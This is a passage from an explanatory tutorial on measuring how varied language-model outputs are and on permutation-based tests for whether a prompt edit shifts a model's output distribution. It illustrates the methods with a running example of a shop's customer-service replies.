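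Measured variety also depends on how metaphors are counted. Another 132 outputs each offered several metaphors, and when the researchers counted every one, the effective number rose to 6.23. A prompt change that makes a model offer several metaphors could therefore look like a large gain in variety, even if the first is always a river.

Sample size affects these measures too. With the four names above, 5 biographies contain 2.5 different names on average, 10 contain 3.2 and 50 contain 4.0. The effective number also tends to be too low in small samples because they miss rare kinds. A fair comparison of two prompts therefore needs samples of equal size.

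### Repeated wording and grammar

Labels only cover features that someone has thought of. Gero and colleagues' grid highlights word sequences that several outputs share. Counting these sequences would find "her side of the bed was cold" even if nobody had listed beds as a feature, but it would miss the similarity between "We're sorry your parcel was late" and "We apologise for the delay to your order".

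In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024), Shaib, Elazar and colleagues searched for repeated grammar by using software to replace each word with its part of speech and find frequent sequences of four to eight of these tags. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but both follow the sequence determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun. The researchers call such a sequence a *syntactic template* if it recurs often enough in a collection of texts. In practice, they usually kept the 100 most frequent sequences.

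They then measured the share of texts with at least one template, the number of templates per word, and how far a compression program could shrink the list of tags, since repetitive text compresses well. When several models summarised film reviews, about 95% of the summaries contained a six-tag template, compared with 46% of human summaries. Shaib and colleagues instead compare the models with a figure of 38% for human texts, which is a less fair comparison because it averages the human summaries with the reviews themselves (29%).

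Length explains part of the remaining gap, because a longer text has more chances to contain a template. Per word, GPT-4o used templates about as often as the human summarisers did (0.041 against 0.040), while Llama-3-70B used them nearly four times as often (0.151). Genre also affects the rate. In summaries of medical evidence, which follow strict conventions, 83% of the human texts contained a template, so a high rate doesn't by itself show that a model has a problem. If "Be brief." lowers the rate among the shop's replies, the shop should check whether the number of templates per word fell too.

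Grammar also says nothing about content. Forty biographies of Elara, each with a different sentence structure, would pass this test.

### Repeated meaning

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tried to count outputs that differ in a way that matters to a user. They count two outputs as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Under this rule, two stories with the same plot but different names count as the same. Two stories with different plots count as different even if both are about a character named Elara, so the measure would miss the repeated name.

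The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs by hand and used 1,000 of them to train a small model to recognise equivalence. To count the kinds of output in a sample, their program compares each new one with a random member of each existing group. It puts the output into the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does.

The classifier's accuracy on the remaining 100 pairs is 79% according to the main text but 71% according to the appendix. Classification errors can inflate the count of distinct kinds of output. If the classifier wrongly separated one in five equivalent pairs, and its errors were independent, it would count ten outputs of a single kind as about two kinds on average.

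Another measure takes less work and doesn't require grouping the outputs. A program turns each output into an embedding and computes the *cosine similarity* of every pair, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average over all pairs is the *mean embedding similarity*, and one minus that average serves as a diversity score. This works on any text, but the scale is hard to interpret. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, outputs to unrelated prompts have a median similarity of about 0.11, while outputs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, have a median of 0.70 to 0.72. A mean similarity of 0.7 can therefore occur even when the ideas really differ. The average can also be the same for a sample of mild paraphrases as for one with a large group of near-copies and a few very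 different outputs.

### How repetitive models are

NoveltyBench has 1,100 prompts that allow many good answers. The researchers wrote 100 themselves, such as "Tell me a riddle", and took 1,000 from conversations with ChatGPT. They drew ten outputs per prompt from each of 20 models at temperature 1. They computed a utility score out of 10, which rewards good outputs but gives no credit for an output of a kind that has already appeared, and gives later outputs less weight. The table shows some of the results.

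| Model | Distinct kinds in 10 outputs | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma-2-27b | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Larger models usually produced less varied outputs than smaller ones from the same family. Variety alone has little value, though. The smallest Llama model produced the most distinct outputs but had lower utility than GPT-4o, presumably because many of those outputs were poor.

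Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 prompts they had written, and their answers were more varied than those of most models. Their names for a grey filly living in the mountains included Jumpy, Oolong and Greg, while GPT-4o repeatedly suggested Silver Mist and Luna. However, this compares eight people with one model asked repeatedly, and one person asked eight times would also repeat some answers.

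That study measured repetition within a model, while Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, also measured similarity between models. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and, for 100 of them, sampled 50 outputs per request from each of 25 models. In 79% of cases, outputs from the same model to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between outputs from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

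Someone who wants 50 varied stories from a model that repeats itself can spread the work over several models, but this won't help much if the models resemble one another. For someone editing one prompt on one model, the relevant measure is repetition within that model. Similarity across models matters more to a society in which many people use many models, and Jiang and colleagues worry that it could make human thought more uniform.

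The paper won a best-paper award at NeurIPS 2025, but its evidence is weaker than its title suggests. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of outputs to unrelated prompts as their baseline for similarity, and almost any two sensible answers to the same prompt would be more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how they identified the ideas. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of all same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a decoding method intended to increase variety. That is still two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so the repetition is real but smaller than the original comparison implied.

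Schaeffer and colleagues' 15 models include Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and older ones such as GPT-4o. Across 12 topics, their average within-model similarity was 0.805, in line with the earlier study, so newer models had not obviously solved the problem. The models mentioned a river in 80.5% of their metaphors for time, compared with 90.2% for 43 older models whose outputs Jiang and colleagues shared.

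Neither study shows that people would give more varied answers. "Time is a river" is one of the oldest human metaphors, and a model that repeats it may be copying a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts from crowdworkers, but dropped the comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

### Why models lose variety

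Developers train a chat model in stages. *Pre-training* on a huge collection of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains it on example answers, and *preference training* pushes it toward answers that people rate highly. The most discussed explanation for lost variety concerns preference training.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that raters like familiar text, so their ratings reward typical answers as well as good ones. They write the reward for output $y$ to prompt $x$ as

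$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x),$$

leaving out a noise term. Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the output, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is its probability under the base model, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias toward typical text. Preference training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the base model. The best solution under that rule is

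$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

When several outputs are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. Suppose a base model chooses among four equally good plots with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$. The training cubes these probabilities and rescales them to 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%. The effective number of plots, based on entropy, falls from 3.6 to 2.4, although nobody preferred the first plot for its quality. This is like lowering the temperature, but for whole outputs instead of single tokens.

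The researchers tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of answers rated equally correct. Raters tended to find the answer with the higher probability under a base model more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it, because correctness is only one part of quality, and a clearly written answer may be both more probable and more helpful.

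Evidence from the training stages also suggests that preferences are only part of the cause of lost variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the diversity of poems, defined as one minus their mean similarity, after each training stage of a 70-billion-parameter model in the Tulu 3 family. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. Preference training roughly halved the remaining diversity, but supervised fine-tuning removed more percentage points. Some of the loss from supervised fine-tuning may be welcome, since base models often produce text that doesn't fit the task.

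Supervised fine-tuning can increase variety as well as reduce it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be more or less varied than the data they should imitate, and that fine-tuning can bring their variety closer to that of the data in either case. Both this paper and the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) connect preference training with a loss of diversity. The survey lists training methods that try to prevent this loss, including one that keeps rare but high-quality answers when selecting the training data.

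Formatting may contribute too. *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, found that the special markers chat software puts around each user's message make outputs more alike, even at high temperature.

Grammatical templates seem to start much earlier, in pre-training. Shaib and colleagues had access to OLMo-7B's training data and found 75% of the model's templates among the most common tag sequences in a sample of its pre-training text, compared with 34% of other sequences from its outputs. The first saved version of the model had already learned them. The origin of the name Elara Voss is less clear. According to Reif and colleagues, it didn't appear in public records or published text before 2023, so models can't simply have copied it from older books.

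### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

If training has narrowed a model's outputs for one phrasing of a request, another phrasing may recover some of the lost variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose *verbalized sampling*. Instead of "Tell me a joke about coffee," the prompt asks for five jokes, each with a probability, sampled from the full distribution of possible answers. A variant asks only for answers with a probability below 0.10, to draw from the tail. They argue that the most typical response to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, whereas a request for a distribution typically produces a varied set.

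The output is now a list of candidate jokes, and the user or the software picks one. This change is hard to assess from single texts because it is meant to make the jokes differ from one another rather than to improve any one of them.

In tests on poems, stories and jokes, the method raised embedding diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of direct prompting. People noticed the difference too. Annotators rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), with these averages:

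| Task | One at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, 93% of the gain comes from asking for five jokes. The probabilities seem to matter more for poems and stories. On factual questions with many right answers, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that a plain request for all the answers did about as well as verbalized sampling or better. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers, compared with 77.6% for the original verbalized-sampling prompt.

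The standard version of the method lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models, where more elaborate versions avoided the drop. Quality also fell when the prompt asked for too many candidates at once. A user who needs only one joke still has to generate five. The model writes the probabilities as text, so they may not match how often it would give each answer. The five candidates aren't independent, because the model sees the earlier ones while writing the later ones. Anyone comparing prompts should therefore analyse thirty candidates from six lists as six draws.

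Raising the temperature acts on each token separately, so this seemingly simpler approach can vary the phrasing without varying the content much. Suppose a model about to name a god gives "Zeus" a probability of 99.9% and "Athena" 0.1%. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers Zeus only to 97%. It also brings the probabilities of nearly tied tokens, such as "One" and "A" at the start of the sentence, closer together. Shaib and colleagues saw something similar with grammatical templates, which appeared in about 97% of OLMo's film summaries at temperatures from 0.8 to 0.95.

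Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested two models at six temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4. Verbalized sampling gave a better balance of diversity and quality than direct prompting, and combining it with a higher temperature improved the balance further. When users can't change a model's temperature, the prompt is the main tool they have left.

Asking for originality is less dependable. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues told three models to strive for novel answers, which helped only slightly. Asking again, with the earlier answers still in the conversation, brought all three to roughly human levels of variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of embedding spread more than tripled, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Measuring only the embeddings would have overstated the gain in variety.

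### Deciding what should vary

People often want uniform outputs, as Zhang, Diddee and colleagues acknowledge in discussing their own benchmark. GPT-4o recommended the same Toyota each time they asked for the best car of 2023. One person asked repeatedly would probably also give the same answer, while a group of people would name many cars. Whether a model should resemble the person or the group depends on its use. For medical or legal questions, a reliable answer matters more than a novel one.

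Some of the researchers whom Reif and colleagues interviewed wanted both at once: the same meaning every time, with some freedom in the phrasing. A single diversity score can't express that. Ten replies that state ten different refund amounts would look wonderfully varied. The remedy is to set a target for each feature separately. For the shop's replies to one complaint, the list might look like this:

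| Feature | Target | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Amount owed | Correct in every reply | Share that match the shop's records |
| Apology | Present in every reply | Share with an apology |
| Wording of the apology | Free to vary | Share of the commonest sentence |
| Voucher | Only where policy allows | Share that break the policy |

The shop should write this list before it compares the prompts, since reading the replies can change its standards. It should also set a limit for each measure, such as no single apology sentence appearing in more than half of the replies.

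The shop's limits on repetition should depend on who will notice it. A customer normally sees one reply, so a shared template may do no harm unless the same person complains twice or customers compare replies online. If "Be brief." makes the replies more alike but also makes more of them acceptable, the shop could reasonably keep it.

### When the target is a known spread

Some tasks call for a particular distribution of outputs rather than identical answers or maximum variety. A simulated fair 20-sided die, for example, should give each number 5% of the time. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues print five rolls from GPT-4o, all between 13 and 17. Five fair rolls would fall within a span of five numbers only about 1% of the time. Six of the eight people also "rolled" 13 or higher, so human answers would be the wrong standard.

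For other tasks, human behaviour is the standard. Suppose a researcher wants synthetic product reviews that match real ones, of which 50% are positive, 30% neutral and 20% negative. One prompt gives 80%, 15% and 5%, and another gives 34%, 33% and 33%. The second has an effective number of 3.0, compared with 2.8 for the real reviews, so its output is more varied than it should be. A better measure is the share of reviews that would have to change category to match the target, which is 30% for the first prompt and 16% for the second.

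Reif and colleagues interviewed 13 researchers, five of whom used models to make datasets and described excessive uniformity as a serious problem. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested its effect on training. They had two models write 1,000 competition mathematics questions each, then trained smaller models on the questions and on solutions from another model. Without this training, the smaller models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics tests. Training on questions written one at a time lowered the average to 30.6%. Questions written in lists of five raised it to 34.3%, and questions from standard verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1%. A person checking the questions individually would have had trouble predicting that the first set would lower scores.

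The same researchers simulated people deciding how much to give to a charity after a conversation, and compared the results with records of real conversations. Verbalized sampling produced a spread of donations closer to the real one than direct prompting did. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small model trained on the human data, although the simulated people still used more complex language than real ones.

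A simulation that has to represent particular people must match each person's behavior as well as the overall spread. A model could reproduce the overall distribution of donations exactly while assigning the generous person's donation to the reluctant one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues therefore also compared the simulated and real amounts for each conversation.

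## Testing whether a prompt change shifted the outputs

Counting refund promises, names or templates requires someone to choose what to count, but sometimes nobody has a particular feature in mind. Suppose the shop tidies its prompt by merging two sentences and fixing a typo, and wants to know whether the replies have changed at all. A *two-sample test* takes a sample of replies from each prompt and checks whether a single output distribution could plausibly have produced both samples.

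### The hypothesis that nothing changed

The test starts from a *null hypothesis*, which here is that the two prompts have the same output distribution. If $x$ is the old prompt and $x'$ the new one, then

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x') \quad \text{for every output } y.$$

Two samples from the same distribution differ by chance, so the test must check whether the observed difference is larger than chance would normally produce.

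There are far too many possible outputs to check this equation for each one. Sampling doesn't help if every distinct text counts as a separate outcome, because 20 replies from each prompt would probably be 40 different texts whether or not the distribution had changed. The test therefore needs a way to measure how similar two texts are.

### From outputs to a p-value

Rauba and colleagues built such a test, called *distribution-based perturbation analysis*. A perturbation is any change to the prompt or the model.

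1. Draw $k$ outputs from each prompt under the same settings.
2. Turn each output into an embedding.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of old outputs. This collection, $P_0$, shows how much the outputs vary when the prompt stays the same. For $k = 20$ it has 190 values.
4. Compute the similarity of every old output to every new one. This collection, $P_1$, has 400 values for $k = 20$.
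5. Measure how much $P_0$ and $P_1$ differ. Call the result $T$.
6. Pool all $2k$ outputs and shuffle the prompt labels, so that a random half of the outputs count as old. Recompute $P_0$, $P_1$ and $T$, and repeat this $B$ times.
7. Count how many shuffles give a $T$ at least as large as the real one. The p-value is $(1 + \text{count})/(1 + B)$.

For step 5, Rauba and colleagues use the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. Sort the similarities into bins, and let $p_0(b)$ and $p_1(b)$ be the shares of the two collections that fall in bin $b$, with $m(b)$ as the average of the two shares. The divergence is

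$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_b p_0(b)\log_2\frac{p_0(b)}{m(b)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_b p_1(b)\log_2\frac{p_1(b)}{m(b)}.$$

The divergence is 0 when each bin's share is the same in both collections and 1 when the collections have no bin in common. Two similarities are hardly ever exactly equal, so if every value had its own bin, the divergence would almost always be 1.

Steps 6 and 7 are a *permutation test*. If the prompts have the same output distribution, each output could equally well have come from either prompt, so the real labels are one of many equally likely arrangements. Statisticians call outputs with this property *exchangeable*. The formula adds 1 to both counts to include the real arrangement. Otherwise the p-value could come out as 0, which is impossible. Shuffling the labels needs no further calls to the model.

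### An example with six replies

Suppose the shop draws three replies from each prompt. The old replies all apologise, blame the courier and offer a voucher, and their pairwise similarities are 0.88, 0.90 and 0.91. Two of the new replies only apologise, and their similarity to each other is 0.86. The third only gives a tracking number, and its similarities to the other two are 0.61 and 0.64. Every similarity between an old reply and a new one is below 0.75. Two bins, divided at 0.8, are enough to group these similarities.

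There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six replies count as old.

| Replies that count as old | Ways | Share of $P_0$ above 0.8 | Share of $P_1$ above 0.8 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three old replies (the real labels) | 1 | 3/3 | 0/9 | 1.00 |
| All three new replies | 1 | 1/3 | 0/9 | 0.19 |
| Two old, one new apology | 6 | 1/3 | 3/9 | 0.00 |
| Two old, the tracking number | 3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 0.01 |
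| One old, both new apologies | 3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 0.01 |
| One old, one new apology, the tracking number | 6 | 0/3 | 3/9 | 0.19 |

Only the real labels give a divergence of 1, so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. This is the lowest p-value possible with three outputs per prompt, however different the replies are. Four outputs per prompt give 70 possible arrangements and a minimum p-value of about 0.014. Twenty per prompt give about 138 billion arrangements, so software tests a few thousand of them at random.

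The minimum p-value can also be higher. If the three new replies had been near-copies of one another, swapping the two sets would also have given a divergence of 1, and the p-value would have been 2/20. A symmetric measure always gives the same result when the two sets are swapped, so the minimum is at least 0.10 with three outputs per prompt and 0.029 with four.

### Why the test shuffles outputs instead of similarities

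Shuffling the 12 similarities in the example directly would make the same six replies look like far stronger evidence. There are 220 ways to choose which three similarities belong to $P_0$, and only one puts all three high values there, so the p-value would be 1/220, or 0.0045.

This p-value is wrong because the similarities are not independent. With 20 outputs per prompt, each old reply enters into 39 of the 590 similarities, and one rambling reply can lower all 39. The first version of the method, in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024), assumed that the similarities were exchangeable. The 2025 version shuffles the outputs themselves.

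Choosing the wrong unit can produce many false alarms. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) asked language models to play shoppers and say whether they would buy a product that another customer wanted. They split 50 wordings of a wish to buy sneakers into two halves. Both halves describe the same product, so a valid test at the 5% level should find a preference in about 5% of trials. Two standard tests that treated each simulated shopper as independent found a preference in more than 80% of trials in some conditions. The shoppers were not independent because they had all read the same wordings, and a wording that discouraged one shopper tended to discourage others.

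Helm and Priebe avoided this with a permutation test that swaps the labels of whole wordings. Swapping whole wordings also limits how small the p-value can get. Five pairs of wordings allow $2^5$, or 32, arrangements. Each arrangement has a mirror image that is just as extreme, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06.

If the shop sends the same 30 complaints with both prompts, it should shuffle the prompt labels only among replies to the same complaint. If it sends different complaints with each prompt, it should shuffle the labels by complaint, so that all replies to the same complaint keep the same label.

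### Energy distance and maximum mean discrepancy

Distribution-based perturbation analysis can miss a change because neither $P_0$ nor $P_1$ compares the new outputs with one another. Suppose half of 20 old outputs follow one template and half follow another, while all 20 new outputs follow the first. Two outputs have a similarity of 0.9 if they share a template and 0.5 if they don't. About 47% of the old pairs share a template, and so do 50% of the pairs of an old and a new output. $P_0$ and $P_1$ are therefore almost the same, and the p-value is about 0.72, even though one template has disappeared.

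The *energy distance* fills this gap. If $d$ is a distance between two outputs, it is

$$2 \times \text{mean } d(\text{old}, \text{new}) - \text{mean } d(\text{old}, \text{old}) - \text{mean } d(\text{new}, \text{new}).$$

The last term falls when the new outputs become more alike. A permutation test with this measure gives a p-value of about 0.0004 on the same 40 replies.

If $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity, the energy distance equals the squared distance between the two sets' average embeddings, with each embedding scaled to length 1 before averaging. It would miss a change that only spread the replies more widely around the same average. Using the straight-line distance between embeddings avoids this.

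*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a tool that replaces the words of a prompt one at a time with similar words and highlights the words whose replacement shifts the outputs most. The researchers chose the energy distance to measure these shifts because it works directly on pairs of outputs and can detect several kinds of change in a distribution.

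*Maximum mean discrepancy* has the same three-part structure but uses a *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two outputs are. Its square is

$$\text{mean } \kappa(\text{old}, \text{old}) + \text{mean } \kappa(\text{new}, \text{new}) - 2 \times \text{mean } \kappa(\text{old}, \text{new}).$$

If the kernel is *characteristic*, the true discrepancy is zero only when the distributions are identical, as *AgentProv* (2026) explains. To audit companies that sell access to AI agents, that paper compares the tools an agent chooses with those a reference agent chooses. Its kernel scores 1 when two choices match and 0 otherwise, so the squared discrepancy is the sum of the squared differences in each choice's share. The two templates' shares went from 50% and 50% to 100% and 0%, so the squared discrepancy is 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.5. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) turns the same quantity into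 a consistency score by halving it and subtracting the result from 1, which gives 0.75 here. The score would be 0 if each prompt always gave one kind of answer and the two kinds differed.

*ASK-NN* (2026) describes an older family of tests based on nearest neighbours. A simple version pools the outputs from both prompts, finds the output most similar to each one, and counts how often the two came from the same prompt. With 20 outputs per prompt and no shift, that should happen about 49% of the time. A much higher rate suggests a shift.

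The energy distance with straight-line distances is a sensible default for the shop because it compares all three kinds of pair and needs no bins. The shop should choose its measure before looking at the results, since trying several and reporting the smallest p-value would cause more false alarms.

### Eight personas and nine models

Rauba and colleagues demonstrated their test by asking nine models a healthcare question, then asking it again with an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" in front. Four personas were medical (doctor, nurse, medical practitioner and medical supervisor). The others were a comedian, a robot from the future, a child and a reviewer for the NeurIPS conference. The researchers expected the answers to stay much the same with the medical personas and to change with the others. The table counts the shifts that were significant at the 5% level.

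| Models | Medical personas | Other personas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Seven smaller models | 7 of 28 | 6 of 28 |

The two larger models fit the expected pattern, but the smaller ones do not. Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust. These models are all old now, so the study is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about current models.

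The study also shows how much the result can depend on the measure, the embedding and the prompt length. When the researchers repeated the persona test with the energy distance, all eight personas produced a significant shift, including the four medical ones. With the Jensen–Shannon divergence, only two of the eight did. Three personas produced significant shifts with the original embedding, and all eight did with each of three other embeddings. At a prompt length of 600 tokens, three of the four medical personas produced significant shifts, and at 800 and 900 tokens no persona did.

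Rauba and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of the personas stayed fairly stable, with the comedian and the child usually near the top. That fairly describes the effect sizes, but the conclusion that medical personas leave the answers unchanged no longer holds. More likely, "Act as a doctor" shifts the answers slightly, and the original combination of measure and embedding was not sensitive enough to detect the shift.

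### The size of a shift and its p-value

A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if nothing had changed, while an *effect size* measures how large the change is. With enough outputs, even a trivial shift can have a tiny p-value. In the persona test with the energy distance and cosine similarity, the doctor and child personas both had p-values below 0.001, but the energy distance was 0.01 for the doctor and 0.14 for the child.

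Rauba and colleagues use the observed divergence as their effect size, but it needs a baseline, because two finite samples from the same distribution always differ somewhat. On GPT-4, the doctor persona had a divergence of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was not significant. The shuffles provide the baseline without extra work. If the average divergence across them is 0.20, an observed 0.22 is only slightly more than chance alone would produce.

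This background variation can determine whether a difference is significant. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) edited 100 patient descriptions in four ways, such as swapping the patient's gender or using more colourful language. Two Llama 3.1 models answered three yes-or-no triage questions about each patient, ten times per version. The researchers averaged the divergence between the two sets of answers over all cases, and tested its significance by shuffling labels within each case. For the gender swap, the two models had nearly identical divergences on one question, 0.0201 and 0.0192. Only the larger model's was significant, because its answers varied less when the prompt stayed the same.

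Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed a significant shift. The tests had less usable data than 100 cases per combination suggests. If all 20 answers to a case agree, shuffling them changes nothing, so the case adds no information. For some combinations, only seven of the 100 cases contained any disagreement.

### Testing many prompts at once

The persona study ran 72 tests, and 18 were significant at the 5% level. If no persona had any effect, we would expect only about 3.6 false alarms. Some of the shifts are therefore probably real, but the count doesn't show which ones.

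Rauba and colleagues recommend the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, giving a threshold of 0.05/72, or about 0.0007, for 72 tests. Only two of the 18 results have p-values below 0.001 (the comedian on GPT-4 and on Llama-3.1-8B), so at most two would pass. The correction keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, which makes it stricter than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It suits a team that would withdraw a prompt based on a single result.

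The Holm procedure gives the same protection and misses fewer real shifts. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) applies it to 320 comparisons of answers to different versions of puzzles, with 10,000 shuffles for each. With only 2,000 shuffles, no comparison could have passed, because the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/320, or about 0.00016, and a test with 2,000 shuffles can't go below 0.0005.

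Correcting for multiple tests also requires more outputs. By Rauba and colleagues' approximation, keeping 80% power across 72 tests takes about 2.3 times as many outputs per prompt as a single test.

### What a significant shift leaves open

A significant result shows only that the outputs changed. The divergence and the distances have no sign, so a p-value of 0.001 is equally compatible with better, worse or merely shorter replies. Someone has to read outputs from both prompts or measure particular features to find out which. A significant result is expected for "Be brief.", because that instruction is meant to change the replies, and even harmless rewordings can produce significant shifts. The test is most useful for edits that are meant to change nothing, such as the shop's tidied prompt.

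The test also can't detect anything that the embedding doesn't capture, which may include the difference between promising a refund and refusing one. Rauba and colleagues therefore interpret a non-significant result as no detectable shift in meaning under the chosen similarity measure, rather than as proof that the distributions match.

The test is also weak at detecting rare failures. If the new prompt introduces a failure in 1% of replies, a sample of 20 outputs has only an 18% chance of containing at least one ($1 - 0.99^{20}$). Even when it does, one odd reply among 40 has little effect on the similarities, and a shuffle is equally likely to put it in either set.

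### When the test finds nothing

A p-value of 0.4 doesn't show that two prompts are equivalent, because a small or insensitive test could also produce that value when the outputs have shifted. To claim that nothing important changed, the shop has to say how large a change the test could have missed.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures how training on harmful advice changes a model's behaviour. For each comparison without a detectable shift, it reports an *equivalence bound*, the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. If 35 of 50 replies to the shop's old prompt and 36 of 50 to the new one are acceptable, the difference is 2 points and its 90% interval runs from about −13 to +17. The bound is 17 points in either direction, which is far too wide to call the prompts equivalent.

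Kaplan also compared two independent samples from each model. On questions about self-interested behaviour, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of 40 model versions, the number expected by chance. The shop can run the same check by drawing two samples from its old prompt. If repeated checks produce p-values below 0.05 much more often than one time in 20, something other than the prompt is changing the outputs, or the test is faulty. Kaplan saw readings of an unchanged model differ by up to about 3 points between servers. Alternating between the two prompts while drawing outputs guards against such differences better than drawing one whole sample on Monday and the other on Friday.

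A finding of no shift also applies only to the settings tested. One of Kaplan's models was trained on data in which 75% of the medical answers were harmful. When it reasoned before answering, it was indistinguishable from a version trained only on correct data. With reasoning switched off, it gave the desired answer to questions about self-interest 30 percentage points less often.

### When to test one feature instead

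If the shop already knows which feature it cares about, it should test that feature directly. Suppose 12 of 20 old replies and 4 of 20 new ones offer a voucher. Shuffling the old and new labels and comparing voucher counts gives a p-value of 0.02. For a yes-or-no feature like this one, *Fisher's exact test* calculates the p-value exactly, without random shuffles. The shop also learns that the share of replies offering a voucher fell by 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly 10 to 62. The test doesn't use an embedding, so the result doesn't depend on how well an embedding captures vouchers.

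A general test can also miss a change concentrated in one feature. In a preliminary run by Kaplan, an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change after harmful training, although two of the seven shifted clearly. Because Kaplan had picked those two after seeing the results, the main study used new questions for them. On the new questions about self-interest, the score dropped 12 points, compared with about 18 in the preliminary run.

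In *Instruction Bleed*, Lin and Liu (2026) tested whether a small prompt edit changed one feature of an agent's outputs, its rating from 1 to 5 of how well a candidate's background matches a job. The agent was built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They added one irrelevant entry to a shared file of rules and ran the agent three times on each of 12 job descriptions. The average rating rose by 0.17, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.31, but none of the agent's final recommendations changed, so someone who checked only those would have seen no effect. The evidence is borderline, because a paired t-test on the 12 differences would give a p-value of about 0.05.

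Testing one feature also lets the shop decide in advance how much change is acceptable. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes three verdicts for tests of AI agents. An agent fails if its success rate has dropped significantly and by more than a set minimum. It passes only if the sample was large enough to reveal such a drop, and otherwise the verdict is inconclusive. The shop could apply the same rule to its share of acceptable replies and run a general test alongside it, in case the edit changed something nobody thought to count.

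## Separating the intended effect from the effect of rewording

If the shop adds "Be brief." to its prompt and finds a significant shift in the replies, the model may have responded to the request for brevity, or it may have responded to the new wording as it would to almost any edit. To tell these apart, the shop needs a *rewording baseline*, the shift caused by edits that keep a prompt's meaning.

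### The R. A. Fisher example

A trivial edit can change how often a model gives a particular answer. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) gave a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the prompt "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" and a second version with dots in the initials. In 168,700 outputs from each prompt, the model said yes about 87.0% of the time without the dots and 94.8% with them.

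The dots may not explain the whole difference. In the main text, both prompts have the same question, but in the caption to the results, the second one ends "Was he a great man?" If the caption is right, the prompts differ in two ways, and calling someone a great man arguably means something different from calling him great. A later experiment in the paper used "Was he a great man?" throughout and varied only the rest of the prompt. In one estimate from that experiment, the "Yes" rates ranged from about 90% to 100% across wordings, so wording did affect this model's answers.

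The enormous sample makes the estimates precise, but a much smaller one would have been enough to detect the gap. About 210 outputs per prompt would detect a difference of 7.8 points 80% of the time, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two rates. An ordinary two-sample test would then correctly show that the distributions differ, but this difference would matter to few people asking about Fisher.

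### Testing against a set of equivalent prompts

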